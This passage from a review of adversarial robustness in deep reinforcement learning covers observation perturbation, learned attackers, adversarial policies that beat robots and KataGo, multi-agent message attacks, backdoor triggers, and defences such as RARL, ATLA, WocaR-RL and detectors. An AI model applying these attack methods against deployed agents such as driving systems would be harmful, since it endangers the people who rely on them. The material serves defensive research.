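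The argument holds only if the attacker leaves one lane open. If U is rectangular as well as large, the attacker can block both lanes, so every policy has a worst case of 0 and they all score the same under the objective. In either case the agent learns nothing useful, so the designer has to limit U to plausible changes.

### What the attacker optimises

Schott and colleagues divide the choices of Δ into short-term divergence (changing the agent's next action, sometimes to one the attacker chose) and long-term reward (lowering the agent's return or maximising the attacker's own reward).

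The survey classifies most attacks on observations, which grew out of work on image classifiers, as having short-term objectives. Only one attack on dynamics has a short-term objective. It uses the gradient of the agent's policy to change the state, and Schott and colleagues report that this usually makes the agent waver, for example between left and right, without much effect on where it ends up. A related method uses the agent's estimate of future return instead, and can push the agent towards states from which every choice is bad.

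The division doesn't always match how far ahead an attacker plans. Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack lures an agent to a target state over many steps, but it appears under short-term divergence because each alteration only pushes the agent towards a particular action.

An attacker can also combine the two objectives. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) trains a DQN to decide at each step whether to attack, and uses a standard method such as FGSM to make the alteration. The DQN's short-term reward is the share of attacks that change the agent's action minus the share of steps attacked. An attacker that intervenes in 10 of 100 steps and succeeds 8 times gets 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The long-term reward measures how far the agent's total reward has fallen, and a weight balances the two rewards.

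The amount of computation an attack needs also matters. According to Schott and colleagues, a one-step gradient attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the agent's network for each decision. Black-box search typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries per decision, which would be hard to carry out against a car that decides ten times a second. An attacker that is itself a trained policy takes a lot of computation to train, but then needs only one forward pass per decision.

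### Training against a second agent

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) addressed the problem of moving a robot's policy from a simulator to the real world. They reasoned that any error in the simulator acts like an extra force on the robot, as extra friction acts against the direction of motion. A robot that can cope with well-chosen forces should therefore cope with many simulator errors, without anyone listing them.

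In their method, RARL, the agent receives the reward r at each step and an adversary receives −r. The agent first learns for a number of iterations while the adversary's policy stays fixed, then the adversary learns while the agent's policy stays fixed, and the cycle repeats. The adversary can have powers that the agent lacks. For example, in the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot hops forward, the adversary pushes and pulls on the robot's foot.

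Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with plain TRPO. Balancing a pendulum was easy for both. On the other four tasks, RARL had the higher average reward even with no adversary present. The best single policies were closer, with RARL's ahead on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418) and slightly behind on Swimmer (354 against 358) and Hopper (3,590 against 3,614). So the training did little or no harm to ordinary performance, and part of the benefit was that fewer runs performed badly.

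RARL policies also did better when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground after training. They did better against newly trained adversaries too, although these used the same kinds of force as the ones in training. The experiments are good evidence of robustness to different physics but little evidence of robustness to false observations, because both players always saw the true state.

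The adversaries found some clever moves. For example, when the pendulum's cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further or let the pole fall. Pushing the other way would have helped the agent slow down.

Schott and colleagues compare this alternating scheme with two others. Training against a fixed attacker is more stable, but the agent can learn that attacker's weaknesses and stay vulnerable to others. When both sides learn, they can cycle through strategies, with the agent forgetting how to handle earlier attacks. Some researchers therefore keep a population of attackers, including old versions, and draw from it during training. In a method called EPOpt, the agent plays a batch of episodes in varied environments and learns only from those with the lowest returns.

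### False observations and the state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory for attackers who change only what the agent sees. In its state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP), the attacker replaces the state s with a state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on ν(s), but the environment transitions from the true state s. An ordinary POMDP has a fixed observation function, whereas this attacker chooses the worst observations for the agent's particular policy.

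In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as every other policy. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show that this can fail when an attacker alters the agent's observations. Without an attack, the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the others. The attacker can make the first state look like the second, and the other two look like the first. The agent then takes the wrong action in every state and earns nothing. An agent that acts at random ignores its observations, so the attack doesn't affect it and it still earns some reward.

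They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, at least among policies that use only the current observation. Improving the worst case in one state can make it worse in another, so a designer may have to choose which states matter most.

A further theorem limits the damage. Let D be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false observation can cause, measured by total variation distance (the greatest change in the probability of any group of actions). The loss of value is then at most αD, where

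α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |R(s, a, s′)|

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 182. The return then cannot exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.055. The guarantee is weak, but it gives a reason to train policies that react little to small changes in their input.

Zhang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training objective. For each state the agent visits, the program finds the false observation in B(s) that changes the policy most, and training reduces that change. The agent still acts on true observations. For a DQN, the penalty depends on whether a false observation could change which action has the highest Q-value. In the lane-change example, altering four readings by 0.06 raised the Q-value of moving left to 0.02 above that of keeping the lane. The penalty would be 0.02, and training would keep reducing it until keeping the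 lane had the higher Q-value by a small margin under every permitted alteration.

They compared this penalty with a simpler kind of adversarial training, in which the agent acts on attacked observations during training. The table gives the average reward of PPO agents without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

| Task | Ordinary training | Attacked in half of the training steps | With the penalty |
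|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Agents trained with the simpler method did poorly even without an attack, so they had never properly learned the task. The penalty did not reduce ordinary performance here, and it improved performance on Humanoid, which has 376 readings and is hard to learn. But a second way of computing the penalty lowered the ordinary reward on Walker2d by 3%. Single PPO runs vary a lot, so the researchers repeated the training at least 15 times per task, and most of the agents with the penalty again did better under attack.

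How robust an agent appeared depended heavily on the attack used to test it. On Walker2d, the ordinary agent still scored 4,480 under random noise and 4,589 under an attack that used the value estimates from its own training, so it would have looked robust on those two tests alone. Its score fell to 914 under the "robust Sarsa" attack, in which the attacker watches the finished policy, learns a new and smoother set of Q-values for it, and follows their gradient.

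The attacks on Atari games could change each pixel by up to 1/255, or one brightness level in an 8-bit image. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps and returns to the permitted range after each one. In Pong, an ordinary DQN fell from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible score, while a DQN with the penalty still scored 21 under attack. In BankHeist, the ordinary DQN fell from 1,308 to 56, and the one with the penalty fell from 1,245 to 1,006. Without an attack, the penalty lowered the BankHeist score by about 5%.

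### Learning the strongest attacker

Four of the same researchers then looked for the worst possible attacker. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, they use the fact that once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker then has an ordinary MDP to solve:

- its action is the false observation x′ that it shows the agent
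- its reward is the negative of the agent's
- its transition function is T̂(s′ | s, x′) = Σ π(a | x′) · T(s′ | s, a), summed over the agent's actions

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the best attack in this MDP. The algorithm has to run the agent but doesn't need its gradients, so the attack works on a black-box agent. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the earlier robust Sarsa attack left the agent with less than a tenth of its normal reward. The learned attacker made the agent run in the wrong direction and get a large negative reward.

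The paper also shows that the vulnerability doesn't come only from neural networks. In a small grid world, the agent stored its policy in a table, with no approximation error. An attacker who could make each square look like a neighbouring one still repeatedly drove the agent into a trap. Smoothing the policy's responses doesn't remove this weakness, because the weakness comes from the route the agent has chosen.

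Zhang and colleagues train against such attackers by alternately training the agent and the attacker, as in RARL. They call this method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). Unlike in RARL, the agent doesn't see the true state, so it faces a POMDP even when the attacker is fixed. Past observations and actions can help it infer the true state, and policies with memory, built on a type of network called an LSTM, were more robust than policies without it. ATLA beat the penalty method in a few environments, and adding the penalty to ATLA gave the best results.

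The main objection to ATLA is the extra computation and experience it requires. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* that training a second learner roughly doubles both, and that in games with image input the attacker's task may be harder than the agent's.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Liang and colleagues' method, WocaR-RL, has no attacker at all. The agent learns a second set of Q-values that estimate the return under the worst attack:

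Q̲(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ min Q̲(s′, a′) ]

The minimum is over the actions a′ that a permitted false observation could cause the agent to take in the next state s′. A program can find these actions by computing bounds on the network's output for all permitted inputs at once. The bounds may include actions that no attack could cause, so the exact solution of the equation is a pessimistic estimate.

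Suppose the car receives a reward of 1 now, and in the next state keeping its lane is worth 10, slowing down 9 and moving left −8. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If an attacker could make the car slow down but not move left, the worst-case estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. If the attacker could also make it move left, the estimate is 1 + 0.9 × (−8) = −6.2. Training on both sets of Q-values teaches the car to avoid states in which a small false reading could cause a crash, for instance by hanging back until the left lane is clear. This addresses the weakness from the grid world, which smoothing alone does not fix. WocaR-RL also smooths the policy, but puts more weight on states where the choice of action matters most.

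In the Walker task, Liang and colleagues' robot earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than one trained with an improved version of ATLA, and its training took about half the experience and half the time. It learned to walk with its body lowered, while the ATLA robot, which was trained against a learned attacker, hopped on one leg. This may mean the ATLA robot had adapted to that particular attacker.

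Schott and colleagues see a weakness in training the agent only in the undisturbed environment. The agent seldom visits the states into which a real attack would push it, so it may not have learned how to act there. ATLA gives the agent practice at recovering from those states, but its training takes more computation, so the choice between the two methods depends partly on whether that practice is worth the extra computation.

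### How strong the attacker should be

All methods that use an attacker need a limit on its strength. If the attacker is too weak, the agent learns little, and if it is too strong, the task becomes impossible. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable. Most researchers try several limits and keep the best, which requires extra training runs. *UACER* (2025), for example, tunes the adversary's force separately for each task and caps it to prevent the policy from collapsing. The right limit may also change as the agent improves.

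Other methods adjust the attack's strength during training. Schott and colleagues describe one that strengthens the attack when the agent does well and weakens it when the agent struggles, and another that penalises the attacker for large perturbations. In 2026 Schott and other researchers proposed "reward-preserving" attacks, which always let the agent obtain a set part of the original reward.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, make the attacker hold back when the agent is already close to failing. Their method, RACER, adds a risk score to the quantity that the attacker tries to minimise. The score rises when, for example, a walking robot's body is close to the ground, so the attacker no longer benefits from knocking over a stumbling robot. RACER also discourages disagreement between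 the agent's two value estimates. Many current algorithms use the lower of two estimates to avoid overestimating value, but attacks can widen the gap between them and make the lower one far too pessimistic.

Schott et al. tested each method by freezing the trained agent and training a new attacker against it. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward over five training runs.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
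|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL (2017) | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
| MixedNE-LD (2020), random noise in the updates | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT (2022), gradually stronger attacker | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL (2024), gradually more rational attacker | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER (2026) | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |

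RACER has the highest mean in all four tasks, but its lead is small compared with the variation between runs, especially on Hopper-Stand. More surprisingly, the older RARL did better than MixedNE-LD and CAT in every task and better than QARL in two, so nine years of refinements have brought modest gains on this test. The paper gives scores for plain soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm underlying all five methods, only without an attacker, so the table isn't enough to tell how much adversarial training helped.

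Agents trained to resist one kind of attack often remain vulnerable to another. Schott and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Erdem and Üre, who found that agents trained against only false observations or only altered actions were still vulnerable to an attacker who used both. Training against an attacker that split one budget between observations and actions protected agents against each kind of attack, alone and combined.

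Training on random faults is also a poor substitute for training on the most harmful ones. *Admissable* (2026) trained some simulated robots with sensor readings missing at random, and others with the readings missing whose loss would hurt them most. The second group coped better with the worst losses in all three tasks. The gap was widest for Ant, where the robot trained on random losses performed catastrophically under the worst ones. The evidence is thin, apparently one training run per task and method, but it fits the pattern on Walker2d, where random noise had barely affected an agent that a better attack could ruin.

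### Leaving out rewards

Schott and colleagues exclude changes to the reward function, reasoning that an agent uses rewards only in training. This makes sense for attacks on a finished policy, but their main defence is adversarial training, and every method described here relies on the reward to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. If an attacker has falsified the rewards, solving the max-min problem produces an agent that pursues the wrong goal and is hard to divert from it.

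The exclusion also means that the survey's scheme covers only part of a backdoor attack. It covers showing the trigger to a trained agent, which is a perturbed observation, but not the tampering with training, often through the rewards, that makes the trigger work. Adversarial training may not find the trigger either. The patch in TrojDRL changes nine pixels by a large amount, while Zhang and colleagues' Atari agents learned to withstand changes of one brightness level in any pixel.

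The exclusion also doesn't suit agents that keep learning after deployment. Schott et al. mention the poisoning of reward signals in energy pricing in their own list of applications. They also exclude changes to the sets of possible states, actions and observations, such as a car losing its reverse gear. A developer who follows the survey therefore still has to secure the rewards and the training process by other means before adversarial training begins.

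## Attacks among several agents, in Standen et al. (2023)

Most of the attacks in the surveys by Ilahi, Schott and their colleagues target a single agent and treat others, such as other drivers, as part of its environment. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn and act in the same environment, so an attacker can use one of them to harm another. In *SoK*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) reviewed deployment-time attacks and defences with such systems in mind.

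In a cooperative setting, all agents receive the same reward, as when a fleet of delivery vans earns one score for the parcels it delivers. In a competitive setting, the agents' interests conflict. The extreme case is a zero-sum game such as Go, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a mixed setting, teammates share a reward and compete with another team. Developers often train a team together, pooling what its members observe, and then let each agent act on its own observations.

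Standen and colleagues searched ten leading conferences for work since 2010, added papers that cited three well-known papers, and kept 57 of the 350 they collected. They found many attacks on single agents but few on teams of trained agents.

### Five attack vectors

The survey sorts attacks by attack vector, a computer security term for how an attacker reaches a target. The examples below use self-driving cars that exchange radio messages.

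| Attack vector | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action perturbation | Changes the action an agent has chosen | Turns the car's wheel |
| Observation perturbation | Changes what an agent perceives | Shines a laser into the camera |
| Communication perturbation | Intercepts and alters a message between agents | Changes "braking" to "keeping speed" on its way from the car in front |
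| Malicious communications | Sends an agent new messages | Announces a car that does not exist |
| Natural adversarial examples | Takes ordinary actions that the victim handles badly | Brakes hard in front of the car |

Standen et al. (2023) have a separate class for hostile opponents such as the braking car, which fitted poorly into the schemes of NIST and of Ilahi and colleagues. They also record what the attacker knows and whether the attacker wants to change any action, induce a particular one, reach a particular state or affect the reward.

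Standen and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors overlap, because a message can be one agent's action and part of another's observation. They still treat messages as a separate vector because the usual limits on an attacker may not apply there. Agents often invent their own code, which people can't read, so an attacker might replace a whole message without anyone noticing.

An MDP has only one agent, so Standen et al. use the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), in which every agent has its own actions, observations and rewards, and the next state depends on what all of them do. An attacker who sends messages or drives a car is another agent in this game. To describe attacks that alter observations, they add four items for each agent i: a function vᵢ that produces the false observation, a tempo Θᵢ that determines which states the attacker attacks, a maximum size Δᵢ for each change,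 and a scope Σᵢ that lists the entries the attacker may change. A second framework describes attacks that alter actions in much the same way.

Standen et al. saw no need for a framework that covers altered observations and altered actions together, but Erdem and Üre's results on combined attacks suggest that one is needed. The frameworks' names depend on the edition. Standen et al. called them OA-POSG and AR-POSG in the 2023 preprint, but later credited the survey, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2025, with a framework called APOSG.

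### How harm spreads

An attack can do damage immediately, and again later if it leaves the agent in a situation it can't handle. Total reward mixes the two effects. Standen and colleagues suggest measuring regret instead, which is the difference in value between the best available action and the one taken. Suppose an attacker makes the car move into the left lane. Staying in its lane was worth 10 and moving left is worth 4, so the regret at that step is 6. In the left lane, the car speeds up, which is worth 2, when it could have braked for a value of 5. This further regret of 3 comes from the car's own policy, and training the car to recover from bad positions could remove it.

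Standen and colleagues also believe that an attack on one agent can spread through a team. For example, if a false message makes one car brake, the cars behind it have to react. But they offer little evidence for this. They cite papers on altered messages and hostile opponents, including one about two-player games, which can't show an attack spreading through a team.

### One bad teammate

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked one member of a team in the video game StarCraft II. (They are not the group behind the enchanting attack.) Two teams fought each other, each with the same five units. The agents had learned with QMIX, which gives each agent its own Q-network and, during training, uses a "mixing" network to combine their Q-values into an estimate for the team.

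The attacker needs to know which wrong action would hurt the team most. The mixing network does not predict this well, because it was trained on the assumption that every agent chooses its best action. The researchers therefore trained a DQN to choose the victim's actions to minimise the team's reward, treating the four teammates as part of the environment. They first tested the DQN by having it control the victim directly for 500 games, and compared it with simpler ways of choosing bad actions.

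| How the victim chose its actions | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The lowest of its own Q-values | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| The attacker's DQN | 9.39 | 0% |
| The same, avoiding actions that are hard to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

They then induced these actions by altering the victim's observation, a list of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. Changing one entry, such as the victim's health, tended to move all the Q-values in the same direction, so they adapted JSMA to change two entries at a time. The changes added up to 8.3 on average, equivalent to moving about four entries across their full range. The team won no games, and its reward fell by 10.62, almost as much as under direct control.

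Ilahi and colleagues report a fall in the win rate from 98.9% to 0%. The 98.9% comes from the paper's abstract, but its results table gives 99.8%. The drop is weak evidence of the attack's quality, because the team also lost almost every game when one teammate simply acted at random. When both sides have equal forces, a team is unlikely to win without one member's help.

The victim immediately left its team and hid until the others were nearly dead, then walked towards the enemy and was killed. Sometimes it lured teammates along, which was the closest the experiment came to a cascade.

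The training method also affects how well a team withstands attacks. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested QMIX and MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, on two StarCraft II maps. Both methods won every game when they were not under attack. When the researchers altered observations, QMIX won 9% of games on one map and none on the other, while MAPPO won 66% and 31%. The two methods use the same kind of network for each agent, so the researchers suspect that the central network used in training explains the difference.

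### Winning by lying down

An attacker who can't tamper with the victim's sensors can still influence what they pick up. A driver can't add noise to another car's camera image, but can change what the camera shows by choosing where to drive. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this influence is enough to defeat a well-trained agent. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. Each robot observed its own joints and its opponent's.

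The victim's fixed policy becomes part of the adversary's environment, as with Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker. The adversary makes ordinary moves rather than creating false observations, so it only needs to play against the victim to learn. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training.

In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86%, though it never stood up and just fell down in a contorted position. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also never stood up, but it did better than ordinary goalkeepers against a typical kicker. In sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary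 won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than the best ordinary opponents did.

To test whether the runner was reacting to what it saw, the researchers replaced its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary, but its losses to the ordinary blocker rose from 47% to 78%. So the adversary had been winning by influencing the runner through its observations, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unusual behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's success.

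In this attack, the attacker can make any move that the game allows. Limits such as ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε don't describe the attack, because they measure the distance between a true observation and a false one, and the runner's observation is true, since the blocker really is lying there. A defence that smooths the policy within a small ε of each observation offers no guarantee here, because the attacker can take up any position its body permits.

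A victim can lose to an adversary without having a flaw. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because even the best possible driver may be unable to avoid another driver who is determined to crash into them. The same problem weakens Behzadan and Munir's crashing-car experiment as a test of the target's policy.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots played worse than people would, so they might have been vulnerable because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo uses a neural network to judge positions and searches ahead before each move. When it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

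The attackers could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when it looked ahead. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but relied on a computer Go scoring rule under which a few stray stones kept KataGo's territory from counting. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

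They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a deeper weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

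Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but the adversary lost to human amateurs, so it had not become a strong player. It also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never played before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

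Standen and colleagues call natural adversarial examples the most feasible of the five vectors but also the most difficult and least effective. The Go attack is strong evidence against "least effective", but it wasn't among the papers they collected.

### Trying to harden them

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network that searched 4,096 positions per move.

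Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, as in RARL. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the local view might explain the mistake. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

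| Defence | New attack | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
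| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from capturing back. The ring attacks differed in details such as the ring's size and the stones inside it. People found all the variants about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

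The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker almost never won once the program searched more deeply, and over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. But the attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computation spent on the victim, including the victim's original training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions that it misjudges.

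Since ε is no use here, they propose three other standards. A robust agent should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, attackers should need a lot of computation to beat it, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by thinking longer. The last two are matters of degree, so they can show progress that a list of successful attacks would not show.

Later research has made such weaknesses easier to look for. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) trains adversarial policies for attackers who see only part of the environment by dividing the game into smaller ones and learning a policy for each. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for a varied collection of situations in which a given agent plays badly. It does this without training an adversary, and doesn't need gradients or a particular type of agent.

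### Attacks on messages

Standen and colleagues found only two papers on altered messages and two on malicious ones. Tu and colleagues altered messages between agents that were identifying an object from different angles. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to find harmful messages without access to the victims' parameters, and attacked three methods for teaching teams to communicate. In one of the papers on malicious messages, Blumenkamp and colleagues added a selfish agent to a trained team. The agent learned to send messages that increased its own reward, and the team did worse as a side effect.

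None of this work considered which messages are worth altering. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, rank them by gradient. For each message m that an agent receives, the attacker computes

P(m) = Σ |∂L/∂mᵢ|

where mᵢ are the entries of the message and L is the attacker's objective. The attacker picks the few messages with the highest P, attacks the agent for which these add up to the most, and waits until the total passes a threshold. The victim can therefore change from one step to the next, which the survey had named as an open question.

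One choice of L weights each action by how much worse it is than the best one. If staying in the lane is worth 10, slowing down 9 and moving left −8, the gaps are 0, 1 and 18, so moving left gets 18/19 of the weight. Slowing down gets the other 1/19, in case moving left is too hard to induce.

In almost all of the 30 scenarios, ranking messages did at least as much damage as choosing them at random, but the new methods improved the attack in only half. The attacker also had full knowledge of the agents, so the results are for a worst case.

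### Defences and what is missing

The survey lists seven kinds of defence, three of which were absent from the lists by Ilahi and Wu: input alteration, regularisation and memory. Input alteration removes the suspicious part of an observation or message, while regularisation smooths the policy. Xue and colleagues use input alteration when they try to detect false messages and reconstruct the true ones. Blinding the runner is another example of input alteration, but the blinded runner loses more often to ordinary blockers because it lacks real information.

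The defences cover the attack vectors unevenly. Nine of the ten adversarial training methods in the survey protect against altered observations, and the other protects against altered messages. Researchers had tested many defences only against the attack they were built for. For 7 of the 17 methods that train agents against perturbations or opponents, the survey records no evaluation of the effect on performance. Standen and colleagues ask researchers to test defences against other attacks, to measure their effect on performance, and to develop defences that work during an attack as well as before it.

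Standen et al. also list attacks that nobody had tried, including malicious messages designed with full knowledge of the victim, and ordinary actions that steer an opponent to a chosen state. They add that nobody had compared teams whose members share one policy with teams whose members use different policies. They expect shared policies to be more vulnerable, because all the agents then have the same weaknesses.

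Most defences are designed for an attacker that tries to minimise the team's reward, but the selfish agent in Blumenkamp and colleagues' experiment had a different objective. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, treat the attacker's objective as unknown by modelling a continuous range of attacker types, each with its own objective. They look for an equilibrium in which the team's policy is the best response to the team's beliefs about the attacker's type. To make this computable, they group the attackers' possible policies by performance.

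## Choosing a defence to fit the threat, in Demontis et al. (2022)

Standen and colleagues found that researchers had tested many defences only against the attack each was designed to stop. Someone with a system to protect therefore needs to know which defence addresses which attack. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) try to provide this guidance in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Their survey first appeared as *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, and the revised version covers 86 studies. They argue that earlier classifications, including the one by Ilahi and colleagues, don't help a designer choose a defence for a particular system. They slightly overstate this, since in their own comparison of surveys they credit three earlier ones, including Standen's, with guidance on defences.

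### Two tables with matching columns

The survey lists about 50 attacks in one table and 37 defences in another, and the tables share most of their columns. The columns on the threat give the phase of the attack, what the attacker changes, what the attacker knows, and which of seven goals the attacker has. A designer finds the attack in the first table, notes its entries in the shared columns, and looks for defences with the same entries.

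| Attacker's goal | Phase | Example | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the return | Deployment | The car veers off the road | Integrity |
| Reach a chosen state | Deployment | The car drives into a dead end | Integrity |
| Copy the policy | Deployment | A rival clones the car's policy | Privacy |
| Plant a backdoor | Training | A sticker on a stop sign makes the car misbehave | Integrity |
| Teach a bad policy for some states | Training | The car always leaves roundabouts wrongly | Integrity |
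| Teach a chosen policy | Training | The car learns to drive on the wrong side | Availability |
| Prevent the intended policy | Training | The car never learns to drive properly | Availability |

Other columns describe the agent. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from what the current policy does, while off-policy algorithms, such as DQN, can also reuse old experience. In the survey, a system counts as multi-agent only if it contains several reinforcement learning agents, so a self-driving car among human drivers is a single-agent system. The table of attacks also records whether the attacker uses a learning agent inside the environment, one outside it, or a copy of the victim.

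The multi-agent part of the defence table has only five rows, and two of them list the same paper on cooperative self-driving vehicles.

### From a threat to a shortlist

In one of the survey's driving cases, Yang and colleagues attacked an end-to-end driving agent, which turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. They altered the sensor input with FGSM, and the car left its lane. In the survey's terms, this is a deployment-time attack on the observations of a single off-policy agent, intended to lower the agent's return.

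Nine defences match on all these points. Three detect false observations, two use distillation, two come with certificates, and two rely mainly on adversarial training. Other threats can have far fewer matches. Only one defence in the table is meant for backdoors, such as the one Yu and Liu planted, which a nearby car triggers by the way it drives. That defence tries to clean the trained model, and its designers tested it only in single-agent settings.

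The shortlist depends on how the survey classifies defences in its tables. It lists the penalty method of Zhang and colleagues as a defence against changes to the environment, although they designed it for false observations, so a search for defences against Yang's attack misses it. The survey also lists RARL under training-time attacks, although RARL's adversary acts during training only to prepare the agent for later disturbances.

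### Detecting false observations

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, three of whom had also worked on the enchanting attack, used the fact that an agent's observations follow from one another. A second network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The defender gives the policy both the predicted frame x̂ and the received frame x, and raises an alarm if

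Σ | π(a | x̂) − π(a | x) | > H

where the sum is over the actions and H is a threshold. Suppose the car would keep its lane with probability 0.9 on the predicted frame but 0.2 on the received one, and would otherwise move left. The sum is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, close to the maximum of 2. The agent then acts on the predicted frame, so it can continue during an attack.

They tested this on DQN agents in five Atari games, with alterations of up to 0.003 per pixel. The method generally detected attacks better than three methods designed for single images, and the sum still distinguished attacked frames when the attack lasted 200 consecutive frames. The method assumes that the next frame is predictable and that alterations made to fool the policy don't also fool the predictor. The first assumption suits Atari games, where the researchers could collect a million training frames per game. They acknowledge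 that the next frame is much harder to predict in the open world, of which a motorway is an example.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, do without prediction. Let J(s) be the policy's error on observation s, measured against the action it currently prefers. The detector takes a small step η along the signs of the gradient and computes

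𝓛(s) = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + ∇J(s) · η ]

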